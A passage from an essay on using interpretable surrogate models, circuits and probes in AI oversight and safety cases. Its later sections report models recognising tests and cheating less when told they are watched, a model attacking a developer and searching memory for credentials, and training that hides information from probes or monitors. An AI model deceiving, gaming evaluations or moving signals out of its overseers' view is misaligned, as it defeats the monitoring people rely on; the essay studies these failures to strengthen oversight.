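Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is probably true of an arbitrary set of nodes, but pruning searches for sets that perform well, so it can find the exceptions where unnatural activations help. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that such exceptions exist, at least with zero ablation.

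Causal scrubbing can also miss errors because, as Redwood Research points out, it cannot distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. In Drori's opposite-gender prompts, for example, "the first person is male" always coincides with "the second person is female". An explanation that also specifies which name the information comes from is easier to refute, because the test can then replace the other name's contribution.

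Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its poor scores had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples are feasible, and would rather judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several toy models. Both views are compatible with the evidence, but a surrogate large enough to be useful may be closer to the models Shlegeris has in mind than to toy models.

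### Random and adversarial ablation

Pruning usually tests a circuit only with everything else switched off. A faithful circuit should also keep working when some of the supposedly irrelevant parts stay on. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, test this on an ordinary four-layer language model whose weight matrices they split into about 10,000 active parts. They multiply each part outside the circuit by a number between 0 and 1, which is either random or chosen adversarially, using gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

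For the text "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the model for this prediction with and without the adversary:

| Parts outside the circuit | Circuit of 6 parts, pruned without an adversary | Circuit of 150 parts, pruned with one |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Randomly ablated | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarially ablated | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

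The six parts form two readable pathways, one carrying the information that "princess" is female and the other detecting that a pronoun is likely after "lost". These are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress the pathways that would favour other words, which random ablation did not reveal. The small circuit also gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is suspicious because a faithful account should reproduce the model's uncertainty too.

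It isn't clear how strong the adversary should be. Braun and colleagues' own decomposition of the whole model holds up fairly well against 20 steps of gradient ascent, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original, but after 160 steps the divergence is over 25. They don't think complete robustness is desirable. A commenter on Drori's post suggests making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit noise in individual prompts.

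Formal criteria help only if pruning hasn't already optimised for them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. A learned mask is trained to preserve performance with few nodes, so passing the preservation and minimality tests would be weak evidence for the circuit it selects.

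### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning altogether. They delete a single nonzero weight from an otherwise intact model and record where its predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules in Python for when the weight matters. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the intact model's loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, the rule's score for recovery is

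$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}.$$

A good rule must apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight on those tokens must recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it on all other tokens must recover at most 25%. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from", and restoring it there recovers the whole effect.

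The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test uses ten separate samples of new text and requires a reliably high average score.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
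| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Published summaries of these figures differ. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract on the ICML site, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results on the single sample of new text. The abstract of the full paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The strictest results, 15.0% and 9.6%, are the safest to cite.

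The large gap between sparse and dense models supports Drori's view that the problem is pruning rather than sparse training. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable description. Some of these weights may need richer rules than short tests on nearby tokens. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a complete set would not be a circuit.

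### How errors in the two links combine

If a circuit disagrees with the surrogate on a share $a$ of prompts, and the surrogate disagrees with the production model on a share $b$, then the circuit disagrees with the production model on a share of at least $|a-b|$ and at most $a+b$. In the following illustration, based on Drori's task, the 19% agreement rate comes from a circuit that is always wrong on same-gender prompts and a surrogate that is right on 81% of them. The other agreement rates are invented.

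| Prompts | Circuit and surrogate agree | Surrogate and production model agree | Circuit and production model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite genders | 95% | 95% | 90–100% |
| Same gender | 19% | 95% | 14–24% |

The surrogate is equally good on both kinds of prompt, so comparing the two models would not reveal a problem. But someone who used the circuit to predict the production model's answers on same-gender prompts would usually be wrong.

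Errors in the circuit and the surrogate can also cancel. Suppose the production model used the second person's gender, the surrogate used the first person's, and pruning the surrogate produced a circuit that used the second person's. The circuit would then predict the production model correctly on every prompt, even though it misdescribed the surrogate and the surrogate worked differently from the production model. Testing the circuit's predictions directly on the production model is therefore useful, but it cannot replace testing the circuit against the surrogate and the surrogate against the production model.

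## What a validated surrogate can be used for in oversight

How much proof a surrogate needs depends on what people do with it. In AI oversight, the work of detecting unwanted behaviour in AI systems, people could use a surrogate to generate hypotheses to test on the production model, to monitor for a specific behaviour, or as evidence in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy). Using it in a safety case requires more proof than using it to generate hypotheses, because a wrong safety case can put a dangerous model into use, while a wrong hypothesis only wastes some research time.

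### Suggesting hypotheses

A surrogate needs the least validation when researchers use it to generate hypotheses, because they then test those hypotheses on the production model. For example, the bracket-counting circuit suggested that long lists would cause errors, and dense models did make those errors. A wrong prediction would have wasted little work, since Gao and colleagues spent only about one researcher-day interpreting each circuit.

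This use requires at most one of the four claims, that the surrogate and the opaque model give the same outputs on the task. A surrogate that can't do the task is unlikely to suggest how another model does it.

Gao and colleagues hope to use larger readable models to find circuit motifs, patterns of connection that recur across models. If frontier models contain the same motifs, researchers will know what to look for in them.

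A wrong surrogate does more harm if people treat it as a complete list of what the production model might contain. If the surrogate has no circuit for some behaviour, they may never look for one in the production model, and so never run an experiment that would correct the mistake.

### Monitoring for a named behaviour

For example, a developer could monitor for deception by running the production model as usual, passing its residual stream through the bridge's encoder, and raising an alarm when a particular surrogate channel is strongly active. Only the encoder has to run alongside the production model, which saves the compute needed to run the surrogate.

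This use requires that the surrogate can use activations translated from the production model, on the inputs that occur in daily use. It also requires labelled examples to check the channel itself, because a stitch tests only the translated state as a whole. Matching interventions aren't strictly necessary, because a channel that is only correlated with deception can give good alarms for as long as the correlation holds.

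A wrong surrogate would cause missed cases and false alarms, and the missed cases are hard to notice. Suppose 100 of every million conversations involve deception, and the channel flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the translation deteriorates and the channel catches only half of the deceptive conversations, missed cases rise from 10 to 50, but total alarms fall only from 10,089 to 10,049, a 0.4% drop that would be easy to overlook.

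A linear probe trained directly on the production model's activations is a simpler alternative to the surrogate. Developers have begun to use such probes in some products, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute. More complex tools can also work directly on the production model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features linked to concealment were active while the model misbehaved, for example by searching a computer's memory for credentials.

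A surrogate channel would have to offer something these methods don't. It might let a developer predict false alarms, because the few weights attached to it show what it responds to. Gao and colleagues haven't tested this.

### Evidence in a safety case

According to the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A surrogate might support a claim such as "the model refuses these requests because of this circuit, and nothing in ordinary use can switch the circuit off".

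The first half of that claim requires matching interventions and a circuit that correctly describes the surrogate. The second half is harder to support because it requires showing that something is absent. The surrogate would have to include every mechanism in the production model that could affect the refusal, and anything the bridge fails to translate leaves a gap in the argument. When Claude refused the scrambled request for malware, the trigger was something the bridge had failed to translate.

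Testing on more inputs only slowly lowers the disagreement rate that can be ruled out. If the surrogate and the production model agree on all $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the highest disagreement rate $p$ still plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After 3,000 agreements, the two models could still disagree 1,000 times per million uses. This bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in actual use.

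No surrogate will match the original model perfectly, and a safety case may not need it to. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) accepts simplified models as "felicitous falsehoods" if someone shows that they are true enough for the decision at hand. This is a sensible standard for surrogates. A surrogate that gets the model's punctuation wrong could still be true enough for a decision about refusals, but its users would have to show that the errors don't matter for that decision.

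Interpretability has so far played a minor role in actual safety arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence that a safety case can use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview bases its assessment of whether the model would attempt harm mainly on behavioural audits, checks on training, early internal use and experience with earlier models. Anthropic says it is also reassured by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models.

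It is also hard for outsiders to check such evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reviews a later Anthropic assessment using only the company's written report. A written report isn't enough to test a bridge, because the test requires the model's activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for giving evaluators more access to models' internals, because outputs alone may not reveal behaviour such as deception.

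Optimists think these methods can reveal what a model knows but doesn't express. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that monitors that see only a model's outputs cannot access this knowledge and must themselves be highly capable. OpenAI hopes interpretability will provide early warning of strategic misbehaviour, but says there is no guarantee that its results on sparse models will extend to more capable systems.

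Sceptics' objections are mostly about timing. Taylor and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts, call methods that examine internals a promising backstop but consider the advanced ones too immature for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that the internals of future systems may not stay as interpretable as today's. The sceptics seem right about surrogates at present, because the only published bridge experiments steer a small model on two tasks, which is far too little evidence to support a safety case.

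### A surrogate for one kind of behaviour

Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged surrogate only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think it could be valuable for safety cases.

A surrogate for a single behaviour, such as refusal, deception or goal-seeking, is attractive because it has much less to learn. However, a narrow task also makes it easier for an unfaithful surrogate to pass validation, and these behaviours are harder to define and test than closing a string. Researchers can generate thousands of Python strings and know the right quotation mark for each. For deception, they must first agree on what counts and find situations in which the production model does it. Refusal looks like the best place to start, because it is easy to provoke and usually visible in the first few words. Goal-seeking looks harder, because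 it may unfold over hours of work, while the bridge losses compare predictions one token at a time.

A more serious problem is that the developer can fit the bridge only on inputs it can collect, while the behaviour of concern may appear elsewhere. Suppose the production model's activations include a number $r$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for others, and a number $t$, which is 1 when the input looks like a test and 0 when it doesn't. The model refuses only if $r + t > 1.5$. If all the collected inputs look like tests, a surrogate that ignores $t$ and refuses whenever $r = 1$ fits them perfectly:

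| Request | Looks like a test | Production model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful | No | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless | No | Answers | Answers |

Interventions don't reveal the difference either. Copying $r$ from one test prompt into another has the same effect in both models, so even the strongest of the four claims holds on every collected input. The bridge doesn't cover $t$, because $t$ never varies across those inputs. A developer who relied on this surrogate would predict refusals in real use and be wrong about every harmful request.

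### Models that recognise tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Frontier models are also getting better at recognising tests, as UK AISI had already noted in May. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

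Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The evidence on that point is thinner:

- Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, a judge connected the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects, the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or in which direction it went.
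- In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the experimenter added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only went from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single, deliberately obvious trap.

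The second experiment closely resembles the example with $r$ and $t$. The model's behaviour on prompts with the added line is mostly honest, so a surrogate fitted only on those prompts might not include the mechanism behind the cheating.

A trustworthy surrogate could help settle disputes about why a model's behavior improved. Mythos 5 attacked a real developer during a UK AISI test, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they recognized the test. An intervention that removed only the recognition could show which explanation is right, which outputs alone can't do.

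Developers would first have to fit the bridge on inputs that vary in whether the model recognises them as tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can detect this recognition from a model's activations, so a developer could use a probe to check that the collected inputs include enough that the model doesn't take for tests. Recorded conversations with real users are an obvious source of such inputs. Rare behaviours would still be a problem, because one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations gives only about 100 examples per million, so few that a linear map could fit them regardless of what they contain.

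Models also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A harmful mechanism found in a surrogate on test inputs should likewise be taken seriously, but finding none there is only weak evidence of safety.

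### When the production model changes

A bridge is fitted to one version of the production model, and versions don't last long. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and peralice's results on Fable 5.2 appeared ten weeks later.

An update can break the bridge without changing the mechanism. If training merely rotated the residual stream, the model would behave as before, but the encoder would read the wrong directions. It is more dangerous if the mechanism changes while the old readings still look normal. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about the *Obfuscation Atlas* paper, describes how ordinary training can shift the concept that a probe tracks, so that the probe stops responding even without any training pressure against it.

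After updating the opaque model, a developer could keep the surrogate fixed and refit only the encoders and decoders. If the losses return to their old values, the update probably changed only the coordinates. If they don't, the surrogate needs retraining and someone has to interpret its circuits again. The developer should repeat the interventions either way, because a refitted map can hide a real difference between the models.

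*A Structured Approach* points out that safety cases from older industries assume stable designs and known ways of failing, so they don't usually face this problem. AI developers already revise their arguments often. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview as very low in April 2026. By September, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain, so it rated the risk of Mythos 5.1 as low rather than very low.

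### Training through the surrogate

If a surrogate channel seems to detect deception, a developer might train the production model to keep that channel at zero. Training could achieve this by making the model honest or by moving the information to where the encoder doesn't read it. For example, suppose the encoder reads only the first of two neurons, and deception produces the activations (2, 0). Training could change these to (0, 2) and adjust the later weights to match. The channel would then read zero, but the model would deceive as before. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a single channel leaves 4,095 independent directions unread.

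Whether a probe keeps working after a model is trained against it seems to depend on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training models against probes for toxic content. The probes kept working after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, but not after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates chosen examples. New probes trained afterwards were accurate in both cases, so the models still contained the information. The experiments did not establish whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic outputs.

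A surrogate that has been used as a training target is no longer independent evidence for a safety case. It would therefore be sensible to keep at least one surrogate out of training, and to refit its bridge after training to see whether the signal has moved.

The surrogate's own training can create blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained one language model, the reader, to answer questions about another model's activations. The other model secretly used a particular word, such as "moon", while avoiding saying it. The reader was meant to reveal what the activations contained, but it learned to leave out that word as well. A bridged surrogate could fail similarly, because its KL losses train it to imitate the outputs of a production model that may be hiding something. The NMSE loss offers some protection, since it also trains the surrogate to match the production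 model's hidden activations.

### A surrogate much weaker than its target

For the foreseeable future, a readable surrogate will be far less capable than a frontier model. This matters little for simple behaviours, but deception may depend on abilities the surrogate lacks, such as predicting what an overseer will check.

Joint training can hide the gap. When the production model supplies the early layers, it may do the difficult part of the computation and pass the surrogate a nearly finished result, as when Qwen's activations made a tiny Gemma model look competent. The surrogate's circuit would then describe only the last steps. A developer should check that the surrogate shows the behaviour when it runs alone from the raw input, and that its early layers can supply what the production model's later layers need.

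Anthropic faces a similar difficulty with models that it deliberately trains to misbehave. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, it found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits its confidence that the findings carry over. A surrogate at the level of GPT-3 would be even further from its target in capability. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A small, readable circuit for such a task would have to leave out part of the mechanism.
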